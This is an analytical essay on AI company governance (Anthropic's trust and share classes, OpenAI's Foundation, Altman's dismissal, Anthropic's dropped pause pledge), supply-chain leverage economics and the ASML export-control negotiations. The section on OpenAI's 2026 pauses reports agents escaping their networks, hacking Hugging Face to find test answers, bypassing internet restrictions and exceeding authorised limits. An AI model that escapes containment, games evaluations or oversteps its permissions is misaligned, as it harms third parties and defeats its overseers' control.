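The trust has a majority of the board but doesn't manage the company, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* notes. Its four current trustees are the global health leader Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and a fifth seat is empty. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule it if the employees side with them. Employees hold their own class of shares, Class E, with votes on a narrow set of issues, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

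The founders lose their power after a 450-day transition, which begins if fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row. When the transition ends, Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them, but the trust keeps its share. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace them all at one election.

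### OpenAI and its Foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It added a for-profit arm in 2019 and capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with the rest reserved for the nonprofit. It dropped the cap in October 2025, when the for-profit became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds roughly 26 percent of OpenAI Group, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public*. The restructuring also gave the Foundation the right to appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors, so its control doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

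Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This requirement protects directors who give up some profit but does little to make them do so. Courts in Delaware, where both companies are registered, rarely second-guess how directors weigh these interests, and members of the public cannot sue over it.

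Elon Musk, who helped fund the original nonprofit, sued over OpenAI's turn towards profit. A court ruled in 2026 that he had waited too long to sue, and his lawyer said he would appeal, according to *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026). Because the ruling concerned timing, it didn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

OpenAI's prospectus is still confidential, so outsiders can't check its voting terms as closely as Anthropic's. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, believes the company will be ready to list in 2027. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* quotes OpenAI's June statement that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". The company was also discussing a possible government stake with the Trump administration.

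### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had complete formal control of the company in November 2023. No shareholder could vote on its decisions, and as the board of a nonprofit it had no duty to maximise profit. It dismissed Altman as chief executive and reinstated him within days. Most of the directors who had voted against him left, and their replacements had mostly held senior positions in government and technology.

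*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, is the most detailed legal analysis of the reversal. Staff threatened to resign en masse. They were scarce across the industry and could easily find other work, so the board risked governing a company without most of the people who built its models.

OpenAI's employees also had a lot of money at stake, because the company was arranging for them to sell shares to the investor Thrive Capital. After Altman's dismissal, outside investors began to withdraw from employee share sales and considered valuing their OpenAI holdings at zero. Bringing Altman back was the quickest way to rescue the Thrive sale, which closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

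But equity can't fully explain why the threat was believable. If everyone had left, their OpenAI shares would have been worth very little, so the staff would have suffered too. Microsoft reduced that loss by promising every OpenAI employee a job. It also played a central part in the negotiations to reinstate Altman and supplied the computing that OpenAI ran on. Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

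Microsoft's offer probably turned a protest into a threat the board couldn't survive. The share sale gave staff a strong financial motive, but loyalty to Altman and surprise at his dismissal also motivated them, and outsiders can't separate these motives. The chapter's account is admittedly partly speculation.

### Whether these designs can work

The Harvard chapter borrows the term "amoral drift" from Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. In their model, a bidder offers to buy a socially responsible company and make it more profitable by ending its socially responsible practices. Each small shareholder knows that one vote hardly matters, feels little responsibility for the outcome and sells. Directors who fear such a bid end those practices themselves before one arrives. The usual defences, such as unequal voting rights or control by a charitable foundation, take power from shareholders.

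According to the chapter, OpenAI and Anthropic defended themselves against the wrong people. Young companies can't afford to pay scarce staff and suppliers entirely in cash, so they pay them partly in shares. These staff and suppliers, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders", then want higher profits just as shareholders do, but they can also halt the company's work.

It considers two remedies. A company could give staff more shares when it meets safety goals and fewer when it doesn't. But safety is hard to measure, and the usual three-year waiting period is far too short for dangers that might take decades to appear. A company could also pay staff in cash raised by selling bonds that it doesn't have to repay if it keeps to its social mission. Few investors want such bonds, however.

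The chapter also criticises how Anthropic's trustees are held accountable. Anthropic's lawyers have explained that the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of shareholders can sue the trustees. Shareholders would presumably sue trustees for damaging profits, but they would have little reason to sue them for allowing a dangerous and profitable product.

Weiss is even more sceptical in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*. He argues that outsiders appointed to defend the public interest usually lack the tools or influence to restrain those who run the company. Investors can get around a profit cap, particularly if they also want something other than a financial return. He warns that a badly designed structure may drive away the money and talent that careful development needs. He advises policymakers to examine who actually holds power before they step in to protect such a structure.

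So far, Anthropic's experience contradicts that warning. Axios had suggested that the company's legal form might lead some investors to discount its shares, but they closed 17 percent above the offer price on their first day. Investors bought them despite the prospectus's warning that management might make decisions that conflict with the company's financial interests. Weiss could fairly reply that investors weren't worried because they agree with his main claim and expect the structure to constrain very little.

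A reasonable reply to the Harvard chapter is that Anthropic's position differs from OpenAI's in 2023. OpenAI depended heavily on one supplier, whereas Anthropic now has large computing contracts with five, so no single supplier can stop its work as easily. OpenAI's staff also sided with a popular executive against a distant board. Anthropic's founders are less likely to face that problem, because they hold most of the shareholder votes and are also the senior managers its staff would support.

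If the directors that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints tried to dismiss Dario Amodei, they might face the kind of revolt that OpenAI's board did, and the founders would also have half the shareholder vote. The trust has apparently never had to use its powers in an open conflict like this, so nobody knows how well they would work.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* recounts how OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their networks in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models, to look for answers to a test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused part of its training for two weeks that summer and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

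In September another agent got around internet restrictions during a training run. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

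Concern for safety could explain these decisions, but concern about liability would have led to much the same ones. An agent that breaks into somebody else's computers can get its developer sued, and OpenAI already faced lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had played a role in shootings and suicides. Pausing training as well as releases is not clearly better evidence of concern for safety, because unreleased models could create legal trouble too. The September agent had reached an outside service from inside a training run.

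Waiting also made commercial sense. Businesses don't want agents that ignore their limits, and an embarrassing failure could frighten off investors before a listing. OpenAI could afford to wait because its previous model, GPT-6 Astra, was already on sale, and by October the company was telling investors that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, according to one of Reuters' sources.

The pauses show that a leading developer can stop for several weeks without an agreement among its competitors. They don't show whether OpenAI would accept a large loss for the sake of safety, because all of these motives favored pausing. They are evidence of the Foundation's power only if it forced them on managers who wanted to carry on.

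### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. It dropped that pledge from version 3.0 in February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

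Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, told Time that commitments by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that if Anthropic alone paused, others would lead frontier development and the world would be no safer. This is a genuine safety argument, but it depends on Anthropic being more careful than whoever would overtake it. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because it justifies continuing to compete however dangerous that becomes.

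Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, compares the timing of the change with the growth in Anthropic's valuation. Anthropic made the pledge when investors valued the company at about $4 billion. The pledge was still in force at $183 billion, and Anthropic dropped it in the same month that it raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation. The blogger acknowledges that these dates don't prove the valuation caused the change.

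Anthropic had loosened a commitment before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safety standards, including the warning signs that would trigger them, before training models that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025 without publishing those detailed warning signs. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the original policy and that its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level.

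Liability doesn't explain the 2026 change very well. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic tells investors it could face lawsuits over harm from its models and might be unable to insure against a catastrophe. Both are reasons to keep a brake. But a company that is about to sell shares may not want a public promise that it could be sued for breaking. Victims also can't recover more than the company and its insurers can pay, so for a large enough disaster, the threat of a lawsuit is too small to make a company as careful as it should be.

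Competition seems to me the wrong thing for voting rights to protect against.

Public shareholders can't have forced the change, because Anthropic had none in February 2026. The pressure came from rivals, and a founder with a majority of the votes faces it as much as anyone else. A developer that falls behind also finds it harder to raise money for its next model.

The founders' later statements fit this explanation. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* reports that Dario Amodei and his counterparts at DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI called in September for a slowdown in AI development. Yet Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down on its own, except by letting in outside evaluators. He adds that Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

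Anthropic has still accepted some disruption to its work. It halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer of 2026, according to its own *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). About 6 percent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week that July. The founders could raise that share without asking the public shareholders, but doing so would leave less computing power for keeping up with competitors.

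### Staff influence without ownership

According to the Harvard chapter, staff who own shares can be expected to push for profit, as many of OpenAI's arguably did in 2023. The 2026 staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* is evidence that they can also push the other way. Many AI company employees own some shares, but a letter doesn't use their votes as shareholders. If it works, it is because managers need them and the public takes their warnings seriously.

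The letter's effect is hard to judge. Chief executives also called for a slowdown, but they had other reasons to, including the summer's incidents, and their companies kept releasing new models. Staff had much more effect in 2023, when they made a single demand of a single board and another employer was ready to hire them. A general slowdown would need several companies to agree, and the most obvious new employer for someone who resigns from one in protest may be a competitor.

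Share sales could change how staff use their influence. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day of trading, and OpenAI planned a sale for its staff at a valuation of $852 billion. Employees who have sold some shares can more easily afford to resign on principle. But most of their wealth may still depend on the share price, which would give them a reason to stay and keep quiet.

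Anthropic's founders themselves left OpenAI in 2020 to set up a company with more emphasis on safety, which gave them far more influence over frontier AI than they had as employees. The new company also added another competitor to the race that Kaplan later cited as the reason for dropping the pledge.

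## Why an input that costs little can give its supplier leverage

Sam Altman feared that OpenAI would be paralysed without Microsoft's servers, and that fear had little to do with how many shares Microsoft owned. A company or country that can't work without a supplier may have to do what the supplier wants. Economists have studied this dependence since the 1940s, and their models show why how much a buyer spends on an input is a poor guide to the supplier's power.

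### Dependence between trading partners

The economist Albert Hirschman published *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* in 1945, after studying how Nazi Germany had used trade to gain leverage over its neighbours. Both sides gain from voluntary trade, but Hirschman argued that they need not gain equally, and that the side that would lose less if trade stopped can more easily threaten to stop it. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, point out that the standard index of market concentration began as a measure of the power of nations, not companies.

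In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman applied the idea to modern networks of trade, payments and data, in which a few central points handle much of the traffic. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the AI supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) summarises the two effects they described. A state with legal authority over a central point can deny its rivals access (the chokepoint effect) and gather information from whatever passes through (the panopticon effect).

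What a state that controls an input can demand from a buyer is limited by $V - O$, where $V$ is the buyer's value with access to the input and $O$ is the value of its outside option. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) builds a model of the world economy around this limit. A powerful country relies on threats because it usually has no legal authority over a foreign company. Even an inexpensive input is useful for making threats if many buyers need it, it adds a lot of value and the substitutes are poor.

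The same gap limits what a supplier can charge, so raising the price uses up leverage. Suppose a chipmaker earns 100 with a supplier's machine and 70 with the next best one. If the supplier raises its price by 20, $V$ falls to 80 and the most it can still demand is worth 10. A supplier that already charges as much as its customer will pay can't demand a change of policy as well. Nvidia and TSMC may have unused leverage, if analysts are right that both could charge far more than they do.

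### What it costs to lose a supplier

Suppose a buyer gets an input from several suppliers whose versions differ a little. The elasticity of substitution, $s$, measures how readily the buyer can replace one with another. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, use a standard formula in which this elasticity stays constant. The lowest cost of one unit of the combined input is

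$$P = \left(\sum_k a_k\, p_k^{\,1-s}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-s}}$$

where $p_k$ is the price of supplier $k$ and $a_k$ reflects how useful its version is to the buyer. Each supplier's share of the buyer's spending equals its own term divided by the whole sum. If a supplier with a share $w$ disappears, the sum shrinks to $1 - w$ of its former size. For $s$ above 1, the unit cost therefore rises by a factor of

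$$(1-w)^{-\frac{1}{s-1}}$$

The table gives this factor for three elasticities. Clayton and colleagues use an elasticity of 6 for foreign goods and most services, and 1.78 for foreign financial services, which are harder to replace.

| Lost supplier's share of spending | $s = 6$ | $s = 3$ | $s = 1.78$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 85% | 1.5 | 2.6 | 11 |
| 95% | 1.8 | 4.5 | 47 |

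The last few points of a supplier's market share matter most because a buyer who loses that supplier must rely on the others. Losing a supplier with 95 percent of the market leaves 5 percent of the old supply, while losing one with 85 percent leaves 15 percent, or three times as much. Losing a supplier with 40 percent rather than 50 percent leaves 60 percent rather than 50, which is only a fifth more.

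A small competitor can therefore greatly reduce a dominant supplier's leverage. Clayton and colleagues argue that an alternative provider with 10 percent of the market could let a medium-sized economy resist much of the pressure from a dominant one. The new provider gains little of the lost leverage, because at $s = 3$, losing a supplier with a 10 percent share raises the unit cost by only about 5 percent.

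Suppliers that act together gain leverage for the same reason. If two suppliers each provide 45 percent of an input, losing either one raises the cost by a factor of 1.35, but losing both raises it by a factor of 3.2. A country that controls less than half of an input may therefore gain a lot of leverage by persuading one ally to join its threat.

The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell as much as the buyer wants at their old prices. That is reasonable for a small country buying ordinary goods, but much less so for advanced chips, because a rival factory already running at full capacity can't take on extra orders. The short-run loss would then be larger than the table shows.

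As $s$ falls towards 1, the cost of losing even a small supplier grows without limit. When $s$ is 1 or below, the buyer needs every supplier to produce anything, so market share is no longer a guide to leverage. This is a good description of different inputs to the same product, since no amount of extra memory makes up for a missing lithography machine. It would not fit two companies that make similar memory chips.

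### From one input to a whole country

Clayton and colleagues extend the calculation to a country's whole economy. In their model, producers divide their spending between finance and everything else, then between home and foreign suppliers, and finally among foreign countries. In the simplified version behind their main estimates, the power of a foreign country is

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\sum_G \Omega_G\,\frac{1}{1-h_G}\,\log\left(1-f_G+f_G\,(1-w_G)^{\frac{h_G-1}{s_G-1}}\right)$$

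Here $G$ stands for finance or everything else, and $\Omega_G$ is its share of total spending. A fraction $f_G$ of that spending goes abroad, and the foreign power controls a fraction $w_G$ of the foreign part. The elasticity is $s_G$ among foreign suppliers and $h_G$ between home and foreign suppliers. The economists set $h_G$ at half of $s_G$, and they set $\beta$, which governs how output grows as producers use more inputs, at 0.8. The result is the drop in the logarithm of producers' profits if they lose access.

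In an imaginary country, 5 percent of spending goes to finance and 95 percent to everything else, and a fifth of each is imported. With the economists' elasticities, a foreign power that controlled 90 percent of the imported finance could cost the country's producers about 13 percent of their profits. A power that controlled half of all other imports could cost them only 9 percent, although the country spends far more on those. If a new provider cut the first power's share of imported finance from 90 to 80 percent, the possible loss would fall to about 9 percent.

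Their estimates for real countries, based on 2019 data, follow this pattern. Much of American power comes from finance, particularly if allies join in, because together they control more than 80 or 90 percent of the financial services that many countries import. Nearly all of China's power comes from goods. The largest estimated losses are about 15 percent of profits for a threat by the United States alone, 40 percent for one by the United States with its allies, and 8 percent for one by China. Losses of national income would be much smaller because, in the model, a foreign power can't reduce wages and other payments to local factors of production.

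These numbers can't be applied directly to AI. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that elasticities are hard to estimate, and that such broad categories may hide China's control of individual minerals. But the formula's way of combining spending, market share and substitutes should still apply to a narrower input.

### A higher price and a missing input

An input's cost share is the fraction of a product's total cost spent on that input. Akimitsu uses this share to separate the effect of a higher price from the effect of losing the input altogether. For a small price change, the product's cost rises in proportion to the share. If an input makes up 2 percent of the cost, a 10 percent increase in its price raises the product's cost by about 0.2 percent.

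A producer may be able to bear even a huge increase in the price of a minor input. Suppose a product costs 100 to make, including 2 for a material that it needs in a fixed quantity. If the material's price rises tenfold, the material costs 20 and the product costs 118, an increase of 18 percent. But if the material becomes unavailable, production stops.

If the product sells for 150, its maker earns a profit of 50 and would accept demands worth almost that much rather than lose the material. The supplier therefore has leverage of 50 on sales of only 2. Its leverage is even greater if the maker has already paid for a factory with no other use, because stopping production wouldn't recover that money.

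Akimitsu's main example is gallium, a metal used in some chips. It makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost, and China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary supply. The Chinese government began requiring export licences for it in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. The price outside China then rose sharply, but this would barely have raised costs for a chipmaker that could still get gallium.

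Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978, says that in an efficient economy, a small productivity change in one industry affects total output in proportion to that industry's sales. Similarly, for a single product, losing 1 percent of an input that makes up 2 percent of costs reduces output by about 0.02 percent. Both results apply to small changes, so they don't rule out a large effect from losing most of a low-cost input.

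But this rule is reliable only for small changes. In 2019 David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi corrected it for larger ones by accounting for changes in the shares themselves. When buyers can't easily do without a scarce input, they spend a growing share of their money on it, and each further loss does more harm than the last. The trade model in *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) includes a similar effect. The effect of losing purchased inputs is at first proportional to their cost share and becomes stronger as the shortage gets worse.

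A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. If a fraction $q$ of the input remains, the supply of everything else is unchanged and the input's original cost share is $\theta$, output falls to

$$\left(\theta\, q^{\frac{s-1}{s}} + 1 - \theta\right)^{\frac{s}{s-1}}$$

of its former level. Here $s$ is the elasticity between this input and all the others. With a cost share of 2 percent, the losses of output are as follows.

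| Input still available | $s = 3$ | $s = 1$ | $s = 0.5$ | Fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 50% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 4.5% | 15% | 90% |
| 1% | 2.8% | 8.8% | 66% | 99% |
| None | 3.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The original rule predicts a loss of 1 percent if half the input disappears, which is roughly right unless the product needs its inputs in strictly fixed proportions. The rule is badly wrong when almost all of the input disappears and substitutes are poor. A supplier's leverage therefore depends on how completely it can cut a buyer off. Smuggling or a hidden stockpile can protect a buyer even if it covers only part of what the buyer normally uses.

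### How leverage wears away

Clayton and colleagues also explain why a powerful country might choose not to use all its leverage. In their model, other governments decide which suppliers to support before the powerful country makes its demands. It can demand anything up to $V - O$, so its targets expect to end up with $O$ no matter how valuable the trade is. Their governments therefore try to increase $O$, for example by subsidising a domestic alternative.

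In the simplest version, every other country subsidises its own financial services and stops using foreign ones entirely. They all end up worse off than if nobody had made threats. This extreme result depends on the powerful country taking every gain it can. If it can commit to demanding less, other countries have a reason to keep using its services, and it may gain more in the end.

Russia reacted the same way after Western countries imposed sanctions over Crimea in 2014. It developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. Clayton and colleagues think this helps explain why the much larger sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect.

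A country can also build leverage by keeping its export prices low. Clayton and colleagues show that a country with market power may prefer to subsidise its exports, because low prices win a large market share and discourage other countries from producing the same goods. The exporter earns less on each sale but becomes harder to replace. In textbook trade theory, by contrast, such a country should often make its exports more expensive.

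Gallium production followed this pattern, whether or not anyone planned it as a source of leverage. Akimitsu reports that Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supply appeared. Refineries can recover the metal while processing ores for aluminium and zinc, and by one estimate could supply five times current production this way. Since the 2023 export controls, companies have announced recovery projects in at least six countries. China's leverage should weaken as those projects start production.

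The most effective threats never have to be carried out, so a list of actual sanctions leaves out many successful threats. Clayton and colleagues instead used language models to look for signs of pressure in analysts' reports and companies' calls with investors. Western companies mostly said they had complied with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China. But the controls on semiconductors also gave Chinese companies a reason to become less dependent, and they responded by spending more on their own research.

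### How concentrated each step is

Akimitsu measured concentration along the AI supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which grew out of Hirschman's work. The index is the sum of the squared market shares multiplied by 10,000, so a single supplier scores 10,000 and two equal suppliers score 5,000. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. These are Akimitsu's figures as of July 2026.

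| Step | Largest share | Index | Shares belong to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% | About 1,150 | Companies |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% for the top three | 1,410 | Companies |
| Chip design software | 74% for the top three | 2,030 | Companies |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 57% | 4,174 | Companies |
| Advanced packaging | 90% | 8,100 | Companies |
| EUV lithography | 100% | 10,000 | Companies |
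| Cobalt refining | 79% | 6,241 | Countries |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% | 8,100 | Countries |
| Graphite processing | 93% | 8,649 | Countries |
| Gallium production | 99% | 9,804 | Countries |

Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises steeply from AI models towards raw materials, while public debate focuses on the models. That is broadly right, but the rise is uneven. Copper mining scores only 1,206 on the concentration index, less than cloud infrastructure. AI accelerators have no published score, but one company's 86 percent share would give them at least about 7,400. Much of the increase therefore occurs between the models and the chips.

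The figures also vary in quality, and Akimitsu grades each one. The index for models uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different developers' models, so it misses people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. The scores for packaging and for the processing of cobalt, rare earths and graphite are the largest share squared. Akimitsu deliberately leaves out small suppliers that the sources don't list separately, so the true scores could be slightly higher.

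Measured concentration also depends on whether shares are counted by company or by country. Frontier model production scored only about 490 by developer in 2025, but about 5,500 by country in the first seven months of 2026. The country figure is based on just 23 models. Many companies compete in the field, but the United States and China dominate it.

A country's share of supply can also give its government leverage that its companies don't have. If several Chinese refiners compete to sell gallium, none of them can charge much or convincingly threaten to withhold it. A government that licenses all their exports can cut off foreign buyers as effectively as a monopolist could, even if it earns nothing from the metal.

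A high score doesn't prove that anyone has power. Akimitsu notes that a company with a large share may be unable to raise its price if others can easily enter the market or if its customers are powerful. The index also doesn't measure how well a buyer could manage with another product, and squaring the shares hides some of the most important differences. If a supplier's share rises from 90 to 99 percent, its contribution to the index increases by about a fifth, from 8,100 to 9,801, but at $s = 3$ the cost factor for a buyer that loses this supplier rises from 3.2 to 10.

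### What happens when all trade stops

Leverage over one input looks weaker when the target can retaliate. Bhattathiripad and Veetil define a country's power as its ability to harm another country more than itself by ending trade with it. Using 2022 data on trade among 50 industries, they simulated an end to trade between each pair of 80 economies (3,160 pairs).

Each simulation cuts all trade between two countries by 90 percent. Buyers and sellers then turn to their other trading partners, but they cannot replace 30 percent of the lost trade. Prices stay fixed, so shortages spread from one factory to the next. The economists then compare each country's loss as a share of its own economic activity.

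The losses are very unequal. In the median pair, one country loses 4.4 times as large a share as the other. The United States is the stronger side in all 79 of its relationships, and China is the stronger side in all but its relationship with the United States. In a break between those two, China would lose 1.4 percent of its activity and the United States 0.6 percent.

Power in these simulations closely follows the size of an economy, mostly because the same loss in dollars is a smaller share of a larger economy. The trade balance hardly matters, so a trade surplus with a partner evidently doesn't bring power over it. Adding the trade balance to a wide range of statistical models typically explained only another 0.1 percent of the variation in power. The United States runs large deficits with China and is still the stronger side.

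The direction of these results is fairly robust. The same side remained stronger in at least 99 percent of the pairs under 13 different sets of assumptions. The size of the losses is less certain because it rises almost in proportion to the share of trade that the economists assume can't be replaced.

But the simulations are badly suited to finding chokepoints. They treat all suppliers within an industry as interchangeable, so a buyer that lost ASML's machines could, in the simulations, make do with some other kind of machinery. That probably helps explain why a break between Taiwan and China would reduce Taiwan's activity by 7.4 percent and China's by only 0.6 percent, despite Taiwan's chip factories.

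A small country takes a large risk by withholding a critical input, because a larger partner can respond by cutting off all their other trade. Clayton and colleagues argue that the ability to combine many such threats is the main source of a dominant country's power. Suppose a small country can reduce a larger one's economic activity by 1 percent by withholding the input, and the larger country can reduce the small one's by 7 percent in return. The small country's threat isn't very believable unless it has powerful allies or can endure much greater losses. Its control of the input may still be a useful deterrent, since the larger country would also lose from a complete break.

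Threats against individual companies are easier to believe. A large country loses almost nothing by cutting off one small foreign company, so the company has good reason to take the threat seriously even if its own government objects. The government may see that the country will be weaker if many companies comply, but each company considers only its own business when it decides.

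## Control over chip manufacturing

ASML is the only toolmaker that has brought an EUV machine to market, though others would like some of the business. An EUV machine prints with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors made of hundreds of layers, each nanometres thick. A laser produces the light by striking droplets of tin 50,000 times a second, hitting each one twice and heating it to 220,000 degrees Celsius. The light source alone has more than 450,000 parts, according to Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a study of how much leverage ASML gives the Netherlands.

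ASML relies on suppliers that are almost as hard to replace. Only the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, and only ASML's American subsidiary Cymer, working with the German laser maker Trumpf, can build the light source. Access to American research also helped ASML gain its position. After the US Congress cut funding for EUV research in 1996, Intel set up a consortium to continue it. Tensions between the United States and Japan kept out Nikon and Canon, but ASML joined and received a licence to build the machines. It then bought the leading American lithography company, which left ASML as the only one with access to the American patents.

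A rival with all the parts would still need people who know how to run the machines. ASML sends engineers to work alongside its machines in customers' factories, where they learn mostly on the job how to do tasks such as replacing the wiring around the light source's nozzle. Canon has spent years developing a different method that stamps patterns onto the silicon wafer, but it still lacks a stamp whose tiny features survive repeated use.

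Foundries also depend on experience. Two factories with the same machines can have very different yields, meaning the share of usable chips on each wafer. Industry insiders cited in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* put the yield of advanced Chinese chips made on older machines at about 40 percent, compared with the usual 80 percent. A factory pays to process the whole wafer, so halving the yield doubles the cost of each usable chip. Engineers raise yields by finding and fixing small faults over years of production, so the foundry with the most orders gets the most practice.

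Even TSMC needs years to start making its existing chips in a new place. It has applied for tax relief on a possible $22.6 billion factory in Texas, where construction would start in 2027. The factory wouldn't make 2-nanometre chips commercially until 2031, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*. TSMC began mass-producing that generation of chips in Taiwan in late 2025.

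High-bandwidth memory is difficult to make because its chips are stacked, and a fault in one layer can ruin the whole stack. If a manufacturer stacks twelve chips and each bond succeeds 99 percent of the time, about 89 percent of the stacks work. If each bond succeeds 95 percent of the time, only 54 percent do. A manufacturer with slightly more precise bonding can therefore make working stacks at a much lower cost. A later mistake in packaging can waste several good stacks and the processor.

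Many lesser-known steps in chip manufacturing are also highly concentrated, and American and Japanese companies dominate a lot of them. In the table below, TSMC's share comes from Clingendael's *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025). The other shares come from Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* and are based on industry data from around 2021.

| Step | Main suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
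| Making the most advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | Over 90% |
| Immersion lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 91% |
| Coating wafers with photoresist | Screen and Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 96% |
| Electrochemical coating | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US) | 100% |
| Plasma deposition | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US) | 91% |
| Chip design software | American companies | 96% |

Factories in Taiwan and South Korea cannot make advanced chips without American tools and software, or without ASML's machines. This dependence mattered when the Dutch government had to negotiate over ASML's second-best machines.

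### The negotiations over ASML's older machines

Chinese companies couldn't buy EUV machines, so they turned to ASML's older immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. A factory can print very fine patterns with them by exposing the same layer several times, if the machine lines up each exposure precisely. The US and Dutch governments therefore based their rules on a machine's alignment error.

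The Dutch government may have thought that giving up EUV sales to China would protect the rest of the trade. Sanne van der Lugt, a China expert quoted by Innovation Origins, says the EUV agreement with the US government included an understanding that DUV exports didn't need limits. According to Dylan, the US government began asking for DUV limits anyway in 2022.

| Date | Government | What it did |
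|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Controlled exports of 11 types of American chipmaking tools |
| January 2023 | Both | Made an unpublished deal to limit DUV exports to China |
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Required licences for ASML's most precise immersion machines |
| October 2023 | United States | Required licences for two less precise models, if the buyer would use them for advanced chips |
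| January 2024 | Netherlands | Revoked licences for two of the most precise models |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Required its own licences for the two less precise models |
| December 2024 | United States | Extended the FDPR to chipmaking equipment |

Under the usual US rules, a foreign machine needs an American licence only if American parts make up more than a certain share of its value. In October 2023 the US government set that share at zero for the machines it wanted to block, so a single American part was enough. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) extends US export controls to foreign goods made with American technology or software, even if they contain no American parts. Most chip designers use American software, so the US government can find a legal basis for controlling almost any modern machine that contains a chip.

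Domino Theory's *Dutch Aim to Create Strategic Autonomy With Chip Gear Export Controls* interprets the Dutch rules of September 2024 as an attempt to recover some independence. ASML could again apply to the Dutch government for export licenses instead of the US Commerce Department, though the rules were copied from the American ones.

### Whether the Netherlands had any leverage

There is some evidence that accepting costs first helped the United States win allied support for export controls. The US controls of October 2022 hurt American toolmakers, Lam Research most of all, before any ally had promised similar controls. Alan Estevez, the US official in charge of export controls, publicly called them a "down payment" to show allies that the United States would share the cost. They also addressed a longstanding Dutch complaint that Chinese factories were using American etching and deposition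 tools to make up for their lack of EUV machines.

The Dutch also seem to have gained time. In September 2023 their government issued licences that let ASML keep shipping its better immersion machines to China until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines there in October and 16 in November. China's share of the company's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023.

Dylan, who previously led policy work at the UK's AI Security Institute, thinks this evidence is weaker than it looks. The US government would not have adopted its 2022 controls unless it expected them to slow Chinese chipmaking, so they weren't purely a favour to the Dutch. The two governments had also agreed on the timetable in advance. Dutch officials hadn't expected ASML to ship so many machines, and their government revoked the licences soon after US officials found out.

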